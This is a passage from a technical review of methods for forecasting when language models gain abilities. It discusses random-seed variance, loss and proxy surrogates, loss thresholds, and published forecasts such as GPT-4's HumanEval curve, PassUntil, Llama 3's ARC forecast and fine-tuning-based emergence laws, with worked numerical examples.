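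*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) infers from earlier results on such curves that extrapolating them is inherently uncertain, which counts against publishing a single best-fitting line. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), task scores more often than not follow no predictable law, and a law that works in one experimental setup may fail in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Lourie and colleagues' finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* limits its conclusion to current practice, and better measurement may improve the figure. For now, a forecaster needs evidence that a particular task scales predictably before relying on a fitted curve.

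### Training the same model again

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that training runs of the same size can succeed or fail depending on the random seed, so some uncertainty about where the jump will come would remain even if the forecaster knew the curve exactly.

In one task, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At the smallest sizes, every run failed the longer sums. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use) per layer. Scores then clustered around a high value and a low value. As size increased further, the share of successful runs grew gradually until most succeeded. A developer training one network per size would probably miss the first successes and report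 the size at which most runs succeed as the threshold.

In a second task, networks learned to count from one number to another, and the researchers picked out individual seeds from the 250 they had trained. With one seed, the score jumped as the networks grew, while with another it climbed steadily. As the networks became wider at a fixed depth, the average score fell and then rose again because the chance of success dipped, even though the successful runs kept getting better. Some of the falling and rising scores that Wei reported might have the same cause, but single runs can't show whether they do.

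The results on real language models need more careful interpretation. The researchers took models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on a mix of news text and questions from the MMLU exam set. They did this 80 times for each mix. When 10 percent of the mix was exam questions, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near 0 percent and the other 25 percent or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better. But guessing gives 25 percent on MMLU, so the two groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to reply with one of the options. That is a real change in behaviour, but a much smaller one than suddenly learning the subjects in the exam.

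Greater scale can even split networks' scores into separate groups. On a task of turning English statements into questions, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70 percent, and few networks got everything right. Most six-layer networks got everything right, but some got everything wrong because they had learned the wrong grammatical rule.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same effect in Pythia, a family of language models released with many intermediate versions from training. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier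 on average, but the timing varied from run to run.

The probability of the correct token stayed very small until the ability appeared, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so no pass mark produced the jump. Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns from the version just after the jump into the one just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. So a single missing component can delay an ability, and the score shows little sign of progress until the model learns that component. They note that their tasks are elementary and their models have fewer than a billion parameters, so larger models and more complex abilities may behave differently.

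*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for larger models, with 1.3 billion parameters, and that substantial variation remained when the researchers kept the order of the training data fixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 runs at the same five sizes of Pythia and found that training was generally very consistent, with a few outliers. These findings are compatible because two models can be alike in most respects and still differ on one skill. A forecaster shouldn't assume that every ability depends on luck, but can't rule out luck for a given ability from one run per size.

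### Forecasting a chance of success

When some runs of the same size pass and others fail, a model family has no single crossing point. One can still be defined as the scale at which half the runs pass, but a developer who trains one model per size may first see the ability at a smaller or larger scale. Suppose the chance that a run passes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five sizes, each twice the last. The table shows how likely the developer is to see the first pass at each size.

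| Size | Chance that a run passes | Chance that this is the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% |
| 4 | 50% | 32% |
| 8 | 70% | 22% |
| 16 | 90% | 9% |

The remaining 1 percent is the chance that all five fail. A forecaster who knew the middle column perfectly and named size 4 would be wrong roughly two-thirds of the time. A better forecast would give the whole column, which lists the probability of success at each size. A developer about to train one very large model needs to know the chance that this run will have the ability, and forecasts for individual training runs need their own scoring method.

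Estimating these chances requires repeated training runs at each size. If a size has a 40 percent chance of success, three runs will all fail about one time in five, while ten will all fail less than one time in 100. This much repetition is practical only for small models. In the addition experiment, it would have given some warning, since a few runs succeeded at sizes where most failed. But no run with fewer than three layers was highly successful, so there was no rising share of successes to extrapolate from below that size. Failures alone give only a loose upper limit on the chance of success. Ten failures in ten runs are still compatible, at the usual 5 percent level, with a success rate of about 26 percent.

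## Whether a smooth surrogate tells us when a task will be passed

Repeating a training run tells a forecaster very little if every run fails the task. The usual way out is a surrogate measure, a quantity that changes smoothly with scale even while the score that matters is flat. Let $C$ be training compute, $q(C)$ the surrogate, and $h$ the rule that turns a value of the surrogate into a score. The forecast is then

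$$S(C) = h(q(C)).$$

Forecasting a pass through a surrogate requires scale to predict the surrogate and the surrogate to predict the score. The forecaster uses $h$, which relates the surrogate to the score, to find the surrogate value that corresponds to the pass mark, and then works out how much compute it takes to reach that value. Both relationships have to hold beyond the models that the forecaster used to fit them.

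The second link is usually the harder one to establish before a jump. If every model so far scores at chance, the forecaster has seen only the flat part of $h$. The surrogate may be improving steadily, but nobody knows what value it must reach before the score will start to rise.

Many forecasts use the average loss on unseen text as the surrogate and a logistic curve for $h$. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this assumes that one average loss is enough to predict performance on every task and that the curve is logistic.

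Errors in the first link also pass through the second, which can magnify them. Suppose the score follows a logistic curve in the loss with a steepness of 10, and a forecaster underestimates the loss by 0.05. If the true score is 50 percent, the forecast is 62 percent. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that curves fitted directly from compute to accuracy extrapolated better than two-link forecasts, which go from compute to the likelihood of the answer and then to accuracy. In one case the two-link curve fitted the known points more closely but predicted the larger models' accuracy poorly, which the paper attributes to compounding errors. This is a good reason to skip the surrogate when accuracy is already rising, but when all of a forecaster's models are at chance, a direct curve has no trend to fit.

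### From the probability of an answer to a right or wrong mark

On a multiple-choice test, researchers can inspect the second link directly because they calculate the score from the model's probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) followed that calculation step by step.

1. The model gives the right option a log-likelihood, the logarithm of its probability among everything the model could have written.
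2. Exponentiating turns this into an ordinary probability, $p(\text{right})$.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the options on offer gives the right option's share, $p(\text{right}) / \sum_i p(\text{option}_i)$.
4. Accuracy on the question is 1 if the right option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

The first two steps involve only the right option. The third brings in the wrong ones, and they can undo an improvement. In this invented example, the larger model gives the right answer three times the probability that the smaller one does:

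| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Right option's share | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.76 |

The Brier score in the last row is

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of option $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. It gets worse too, although it is a continuous measure.

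To see how often this happens, Schaeffer's team tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest models had 13 billion parameters, and most families included versions saved partway through training. For each question, the team calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct option. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities didn't change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing the correct option's probability by the total probability of the listed options cut the figure to 40 percent. Switching from that score to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.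 The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

Some of that final drop is an artefact, because a single question scores only 0 or 1, which limits how high its correlation can be. Even if models switched cleanly from wrong to right at some level of compute and stayed right, the rank correlation would exceed 0.75 only if the switch came in the middle half of the models. If only the top fifth of them got the question right, it would reach about 0.69. The drop from 90 to 40 percent is stronger evidence because log-likelihoods and shares both vary continuously, so it doesn't have this problem.

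The mirage paper made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023 by switching to the Brier score. The same score failed to restore predictability in 2024, which doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a curve can lose its jump and still be hard to forecast. The Brier score is computed from the shares, so it can't recover information that the division has already lost. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* conjectures that the mirage paper divided each Brier score by the number of options. Guessing would then score 0.25 on a two-option task, 0.1875 with four options and 0.16 with five, and only the largest model beats those figures on the four tasks that the mirage paper plotted. If so, the objection that a Brier score can improve without any learning applies to most of the smooth improvement reported in 2023.

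Schaeffer's team argue that accidents on single questions don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them rivals the right answer. This seems right for the second link. Average accuracy may still follow a smooth curve, but to calculate it, a forecaster needs the probability of both the right answer and the most likely wrong answer on each question.

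A possible remedy, according to the team, is to forecast the wrong options too. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, so the wrong ones may have scaling laws of their own. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability on wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude, and the paper does not establish whether a usable trend can be fitted for each option on each question. It also reports only correlations among existing models and does not forecast a larger one, so it explains why the second link is weak without measuring how far off a forecast would be.

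### A threshold in the loss

*Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, uses a more general surrogate, the model's loss on its training text. They trained three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested versions saved about every 43 billion tokens on 12 tasks. When they plotted scores against loss, the points from all three models fell on a single curve for each task, so a small model with a loss of 2.0 did about as well as a large one with the same loss. When they plotted scores against compute, the points separated by model size on most tasks.

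On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were the exam sets MMLU and C-Eval, the school maths word problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

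If the threshold in the loss is $\eta$, and the loss follows a power law in model size with a floor $L_\infty$, the model size at which the score leaves chance is

$$N^* = N_0(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N},$$

where $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ are fitted constants. This looks like the forecast that the critics asked for, because it names a size. It needs an accurate $\eta$, however. With an invented floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.3, changing the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 makes $N^*$ about twice as large. And it gives the size at which the score leaves chance, not the crossing point for a 50 percent pass mark.

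The larger difficulty is that Du's team read the 2.2 threshold off curves that had already turned upward. Nothing happens to the loss itself at 2.2, and scores on the other eight tasks don't change course there. Someone who had only the models with higher losses would have seen four flat curves and had no reason to choose 2.2 over 2.0 or 1.5. Du's team acknowledges that extrapolating from models with a higher loss can't predict such abilities, and that further thresholds may or may not appear at larger scales.

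Four tasks share the threshold, which makes it look less arbitrary, though the four are really two pairs of similar tasks. Du's team suggest that difficulty separates them from the other eight. The reading test RACE has nearly the same format as MMLU, but each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, and RACE scores rise from the start. The difficulty explanation is plausible, but the team found it after seeing the curves. To use it, a forecaster would need a measure of difficulty that gives a threshold of 2.2 for MMLU without using MMLU scores.

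Du's team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on the same mixture of text. These stayed near chance on all four tasks, which fits the claim but can't show what happens below the threshold. The team then checked two outside families, LLaMA and Pythia. On each of six tasks, most points from the different LLaMA sizes fell on one curve, except early in the 65-billion-parameter model's training, when it did worse than smaller models at the same loss. Most of Pythia's points also fell on one curve. This is decent evidence that loss matters more than size, but neither family can test the threshold, because the largest Pythia model scores no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and the LLaMA developers did not publish the necessary curves.

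Pythia does show that 2.2 is not a universal threshold. The four Pythia models that the paper plots have losses of roughly 1.6 to 1.9 on the Pile, the collection of text they learned from, yet they haven't learned to answer MMLU questions. This doesn't refute Du and colleagues, who say that losses from different collections of text aren't comparable. Some text is easier to predict, and a tokenizer that cuts text into shorter pieces lowers the loss per token. In the abstract of their paper's first version, they wrote that models with the same loss perform equally well. The final version adds the condition that the text, the tokenizer and the architecture stay the same.

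A fairer comparison would use one public text for every model, and a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}.$$

With tokens that average four bytes, a loss of 2.2 is about 0.79 bits per byte. A model whose tokens average three bytes reaches the same bits per byte at a loss of 1.65. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses this unit for models of 14 to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and some on paraphrases. On every task, all the runs fall on a single monotonic curve. The second link therefore seems to hold across model sizes and ways of stretching a limited supply of text, at least among small models and within the range tested.

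To test the threshold properly, someone could now convert it to bits per byte on a public text and record it for the same four tasks before applying it to a model family with different training data and a different tokenizer. The claim would fail if that family still scored at chance with a loss well below the threshold, or started improving with a loss well above it. There is some reason to doubt that the threshold would hold. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that models trained with equal compute on different text got different scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description, and on a set of hard BIG-bench tasks, though differences in loss may explain this. Even if the threshold held, it would help only with tasks that some model family has already begun to solve.

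### Averages over tasks, and tasks taken singly

The best result for loss as a surrogate comes from forecasting many tasks together. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They fitted one curve from compute to loss, and another from the loss $L$ to the average error rate on 17 tasks:

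$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k e^{-\gamma L}.$$

The mirage paper's formula for exact match is the special case in which $\epsilon$ and $k$ are both 1 and $\gamma$ is the length of the answer. Gadre's team fitted all three constants to the data, then predicted the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from models that together used a twentieth of its training compute. The table shows how far each prediction was from the true error rate, as a percentage of that rate.

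| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | LAMBADA (final word of a passage) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 15% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 14% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 17% | 82% |

The forecasts of the averages are impressively close, though the 0.05 percent miss must be partly luck, because the same method missed by 3.6 percent on another model trained on RedPajama. The forecasts for single tasks are much less accurate. If a model's true error rate were 30 percent, a forecast that missed by 80 percent would be either 54 or 6 percent. A forecast of 54 percent would put the model's accuracy at 46 percent, below a 50 percent pass mark, when it actually gets 70 percent right.

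An average is easier to forecast partly because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it also hides jumps. If one of the 17 tasks jumps from 0 to 80 percent, the average rises by less than five points. Gadre's team also sensibly kept only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had already beaten chance by ten points, to measure signal rather than noise. They report that adding tasks near chance, such as MMLU, doesn't invalidate their results, but the main forecasts leave out the tasks that had yet to jump.

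Their experiments also show that the link to task error is the weaker one. They could predict the loss of a model trained with 300 times as much compute as the models they fitted, with an error of 0.7 percent. For error rates on tasks, they could extrapolate by only a factor of 20 in compute, and only by adding a 1.4-billion-parameter model to the fit. Without that model, the prediction error for the RedPajama average grew from 0.05 to 10.64 percent.

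In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho looked separately at all 46 tasks that Gadre's team had tested. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, the score followed a straight line once they had transformed the loss. On some of the other 28, the score got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, showed no trend or was too noisy to read. On the rest, the score improved suddenly, and an S-curve fitted better.

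The 39 percent figure describes how well a certain kind of curve fits existing scores, not the share of tasks on which a forecast of a larger model came true. That share could be lower, because a line that fits so far may still bend. It could also be higher, because a forecaster with a good reason to use an S-curve might succeed on some of the breakthrough tasks.

Changing the text used to measure the loss could alter the second link even when the models and tasks stayed the same. When the loss was measured on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss, probably because C4 is filtered English web text, and a model trained on it has to become quite good in general before it predicts code as well as a RedPajama model does. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering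 test, RedPajama looked better with one text and C4 with the other. If forecasters pick the validation text after seeing the scores, hindsight can therefore influence that choice too.

The test set-up also affects the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that Gadre's team and another project, DataDecide, had both used. Three of the ten showed visibly different trends in the two projects. On CommonsenseQA, the score changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's, which used more answer choices per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DataDecide's scores showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, and a trend appeared over a wider range. On MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the curves differed in shape and amount of noise.

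These counterexamples come from two projects and may share flaws that nobody has noticed. Lourie, Hu and Cho advise checking the trend in one's own set-up. That works if models have already made progress on the task, but a forecaster waiting for a score to rise above chance has no trend to check.

### Ranking models and locating a crossing point

A surrogate designed for the task might do better than a general loss. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) show a model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognize a good next step when given the earlier ones, so these predictions can improve while accuracy is still at chance. The team compute 80 proxy metrics by averaging each of ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's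 five most likely ones, in eight ways, such as giving rare tokens more weight.

In their first experiment, they ranked 18 models on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. On held-out tests, a combination of the 80 metrics had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. In the second, they trained tiny models on 25 candidate collections of text and used a single metric to predict which collection in each pair would produce the better billion-parameter model. The predictions were correct for more than 85 percent of the pairs and took about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute.

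Those results are useful to a developer choosing between options, but a ranking doesn't show where accuracy will cross a pass mark. If three models have proxy values of 1, 2 and 3, accuracies of 2, 3 and 4 percent fit the ranking perfectly, and so do accuracies of 2, 60 and 90 percent. Only the second set crosses a 50 percent pass mark. The correlation of 0.81 would likewise be the same whether or not any model crossed that mark.

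The ranking experiment also provides a rare measurement of how much hindsight improves the apparent results. When Patel and colleagues picked the best single metric using all the test scores, its average correlation was 0.62. When they picked it using other tests and only some of the models, the average was 0.54. For the best combination of three metrics, the average fell from 0.88 to 0.78. Reporting only the larger numbers would have overstated how well the metrics work on a new test.

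The third experiment comes closer to forecasting a crossing point, because it predicts accuracy itself. The team followed one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and predicted the model's accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. They chose the metric for each benchmark by fitting the first half of the early results and checking the fit against the second half, so they didn't use the final score to choose it. Their forecasts missed by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from the number of training steps.

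The proxy's advantage varied by benchmark. Its forecast was the best of the three on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, where it missed by 0.3 points and the loss forecast missed by 9.4. On ARC Easy, the loss forecast missed by 0.1 points and the proxy by 4.9. On OpenBookQA, the forecast from training steps was almost exact, while the proxy missed by 6.9. The averages alone therefore don't show which surrogate to trust for a particular task.

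All of this comes from one model of one size, and Patel's team say they don't know whether the curves would hold across sizes. On the hard reasoning tests, they extrapolated only the surrogate metrics, not accuracy, to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3 percent of each metric's range. So for those tests they have good evidence for the first link, from training to the surrogate, but none yet that the surrogate can predict when accuracy will rise sharply. A model could assign high probability to every step of an expert's proof, given the steps before it, and still be unable to write the proof.

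## Methods that predict a larger model from smaller ones

Researchers have predicted larger models' scores from those of smaller models, sometimes very closely. How strongly such a prediction shows foresight depends not only on its accuracy but also on which choices the forecasters fixed before they knew the larger model's result, and on whether they picked the task because they already knew that scores on it jump.

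### GPT-4's coding forecast

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It concerns HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that ask for short Python functions. An answer passes only if the code passes every test for that problem. OpenAI's developers estimated how often smaller models passed each problem and fitted the curve

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log r(C)] = \alpha C^{-k},$$

where $r(C)$ is the pass rate on a problem at training compute $C$, the average runs over a chosen set of problems $P$, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The models in the fit had no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

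OpenAI says it registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them, so the sorting didn't depend on GPT-4's answers. The published plot covers only the third easiest group, about 25 problems if the groups were equal in size, and the curve passes very close to GPT-4's result. OpenAI says the other forecasts did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest group. It gives no error figure for any of the six.

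The 15 missing problems are only 9 percent of the test, but they matter most for emergence. OpenAI couldn't estimate very low pass rates, so it limited the fit to problems that every model in it solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This excludes any problem that the small models never solve and a larger one suddenly does.

The forecast is also of GPT-4's average log pass rate, which doesn't determine how many problems it solves. Suppose one model passes one problem 1 percent of the time and a second problem every time, while another model passes both 10 percent of the time. Their average log pass rates are the same, but their average pass rates are 50.5 and 10 percent. Someone who had set a 50 percent pass mark for the whole test couldn't have used OpenAI's curve to predict where models would cross it.

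Outsiders can't repeat the fit because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and training method. Still, the forecast spanned a thousandfold increase in compute and used problem groups set from the smaller models' results, which is strong evidence that some coding scores can be predicted well in advance.

GPT-4 reversed the trend of the smaller models on another task, Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet, based on the bet's expected value rather than its outcome. For example, a player who takes a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $5 is wrong to take it, even if they win, because the expected result is a loss of $89.50. The solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because judging those bets by their outcomes would also give the right answers. According to *Agentic Large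 Language Models* (2026), models generally start near chance on this task and fall below it at around $10^{22}$ training FLOPs.

Anyone who extended that decline to GPT-4 would have got the direction wrong. OpenAI cites the task as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. The task comes from a competition that collected tasks on which larger models do worse, so it is weak evidence about how often trends reverse. But it shows that a trend can reverse within the range of scale that developers care about. OpenAI planned to register predictions for various abilities before future large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

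### Sampling until an answer passes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to check OpenAI's claim openly, with smaller models. They needed to measure pass rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect.

Their method, PassUntil, draws one answer at a time and checks it before drawing the next. It stops when $r$ answers have passed. If that takes $K$ draws, the estimated pass rate is

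$$PU = \frac{r}{K}.$$

They usually set $r$ to 1 or 2 and capped the draws at 100,000, or 10,000 on HumanEval. Their pass-rate estimate is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed number of draws most probable, but with so few successes it is too high on average. With $r = 1$ and a true pass rate of 1 percent, the average estimate is about 4.7 percent. The overestimate is proportionally larger for weaker models, so it can make a curve look flatter than it is. A larger $r$ reduces the problem but requires more draws.

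Hu and colleagues assume that the pass rate follows $\exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, which is the same formula the mirage paper uses. They trained two series of models on different mixtures of code and text. Each series had seven sizes, from about 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and they used the six smaller models to predict the largest.

They made the prediction both by fitting a single curve to the average pass rate on the whole test and by fitting a separate curve to each question, because pass rates rise much faster on some questions than on others. Between the smallest and the largest fitted model, the pass rate rose from 0.4 to 80 percent on one HumanEval question and from 0 to 0.8 percent on another. For questions with too few successes to fit, they predicted the loss on a correct answer and converted it into a pass rate, using the relation they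 had found on easier questions.

| Test and model series | Pass rate of the 2.4-billion model | Forecast from a single curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

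The 0.05 percent error given in the paper's abstract is the best result in the table. The other three question-by-question forecasts missed by about 3, 2 and 19 percent of the true pass rate. Even with 1,000 draws on every HumanEval problem, chance would typically move the measured pass rate by up to 1 percent of its value, so a miss of 0.05 percent is partly luck. The forecasts are still good, but they extend only a short distance, since the 2.4-billion-parameter model used about 2.5 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Its highest pass rate was 6 percent, so none of the forecasts predicted where the pass rate would cross 50 percent.

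Hu and colleagues write that they predicted the model's coding score before training it, but the paper contains no dated record of the prediction. They removed 9 of the 50 Emoji Movie questions and 3 of the 50 on dates. Emoji Movie asks for the film that a row of emoji describes, and an answer passes if it contains the title anywhere, so a model can easily get a film called "It" right by accident. Large and small models did about equally well on such questions. Removing them makes sense, and the team say they chose them by looking at the questions, without using the 2.4-billion-parameter model's results. But when researchers sample a model until it succeeds, a lucky accident among 100,000 attempts can look like the beginnings of an ability.

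Emoji Movie is also the test they describe as a standard example of emergence. The question-by-question method did worst there, and the single curve did better, missing by 9 percent. With only one such test, it is hard to know whether the difference is meaningful.

Hu and colleagues also tested models on eight more tasks that involve unusual patterns, such as rewriting dates in an odd format. Pass rates on five of them rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models didn't pass often enough to give a full curve. The team fitted the results on these tasks but didn't try to predict them.

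They prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula. The steps that improve fastest soon stop causing failures, so the slowest ones come to cause most of the remaining failures, and progress slows. They propose instead that a model contains several internal mechanisms for a task, and that the best one determines the pass rate. As a made-up example of how this would affect a forecast, suppose the pass rate is $\exp(-6N^{-0.1})$ with mechanism A and $\exp(-60/N)$ with mechanism B.

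| Model size $N$ | Mechanism A | Mechanism B | Pass rate on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | almost 0 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.85% | 0.25% | 0.85% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 55% | 55% |

A forecaster who fitted the formula to sizes 1 to 10 would recover mechanism A perfectly but put the 50 percent crossing at a size of about 2 billion, when the true crossing is at 87. Measuring the task's pass rate more finely wouldn't help, because mechanism B doesn't affect the pass rate until just past size 10. The evidence that real models work this way is thin, since Hu and colleagues show only that two mechanisms fit the curves better than one, and two mechanisms have twice as many constants to adjust.

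### Llama 3's forecast for a multiple-choice test

PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because guesses pass too often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) instead forecasts the largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge from the probability the model would give to correct answers. Meta trained small models with between $6\cdot10^{18}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOPs and fitted a straight line relating compute to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. It then fitted an S-curve relating negative log-likelihood to accuracy, using the small models and the older Llama 2 family.

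The largest Llama 3 model used $3.8\cdot10^{25}$ FLOPs, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models. Meta's developers call the forecast "quite accurate" and say it only slightly underestimates the final score, but they don't report the size of the error.

The step from likelihood to accuracy extrapolates over a much smaller range of compute. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about $8.4\cdot10^{23}$ FLOPs at the usual six operations per parameter per token. The new model took about 45 times as much. Meta had trained Llama 2 on different text with a different tokenizer, but using it was sensible because surrogates tend to fail at this step, since accuracy also depends on the probability of the wrong options, as Schaeffer and colleagues found.

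The developers present the method as a way to forecast results before training starts. It could have produced such a forecast, but they don't mention registering one. They also show results only for ARC Challenge, so a reader can't tell whether they tried other benchmarks or how those turned out. ARC Challenge was a relatively easy choice for both steps. Likelihood rises very steadily with compute on it, and nobody was waiting for a jump, since GPT-3.5 had already scored 85.2 percent.

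### Fine-tuning small models to bring the jump forward

Prediction is harder when every available model is still at chance on a task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) address this case by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning lets weaker models beat chance, and the more examples they get, the weaker a model can be and still do so. The researchers measure how the point at which models begin to beat chance moves as they reduce the number of examples, then extrapolate to the five to seven examples in an ordinary prompt.

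The procedure goes as follows.

1. Take versions of a small model saved at different points in its training, each with its own loss $L$.
2. Fine-tune every version on subsets of the examples, of several sizes $D$, and test the results.
3. Describe the scores with a line that is flat at first and then rises, $S = A\max(E-L,\,0)+B$. Here $B$ is the floor, $A$ is the slope and $E$ is the loss at which the score leaves the floor.
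4. Let $E$ depend on the number of examples through the "emergence law", $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$, and fit all the constants together.
5. Set $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt. The resulting $E$ is the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

With natural logarithms and the invented constants $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.8$, a model given 1,000 examples starts to improve at a loss of 2.28. With 300 examples, the loss has to fall to 2.13 before the model improves, and with only the five examples in a prompt, to 1.83. The smallest subsets that still produced a rise often had a few hundred examples, so predicting the five-example case means extrapolating the law to far fewer examples than it was fitted on.

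Snell and colleagues fitted the law to a 3-billion-parameter model from the open family OpenLLaMA and checked its forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. To test how early the method works, they removed the later saved versions and refitted the law. The lead is the compute of the earliest model that scored above the floor, divided by the compute of the most advanced version in the earliest successful fit.

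| Task | Miss with all saved versions | Lead in compute | Miss with one more version removed than at that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times | 0.664 |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times | not reported |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 0.064 | 2.3 times | 0.165 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times | 0.985 |

This method makes progress on a problem that plain extrapolation can't solve. Changing the measure wouldn't have solved it either, since Snell and colleagues saw the same late rise on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a continuous measure based on log-probability.

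But LLaMA 2's loss fell by only 0.1 between its 13- and 34-billion-parameter models, so on that family's curve a successful forecast, which can miss by 0.1, could be wrong by a factor of about 2.6 in model size. That factor is larger than the lead on CoLA or CommonsenseQA. The misses in the last column are far larger. Loss varies by only 0.25 across the whole LLaMA 2 family, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so a forecast that misses by 0.66 gives no useful estimate of model size.

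The leads also depend on hindsight, because a forecaster can't tell in advance which early fit will be the first to succeed. On GSM8K, a fit failed between two that succeeded, missing by 0.110. Snell and colleagues attributed the failure to noise, which is plausible for such a narrow miss, and counted the earlier success. Counting only the successes after the failure would cut the lead from 3.9 to about 1.3.

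The stated uncertainty was also too small. On MMLU and CoLA, the true threshold lay outside the forecast's 90 percent interval. The results could also depend on which examples were in the subsets. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast missed by 0.035 with one random sample at each size and by 1.557 with another. The main fits use both samples.

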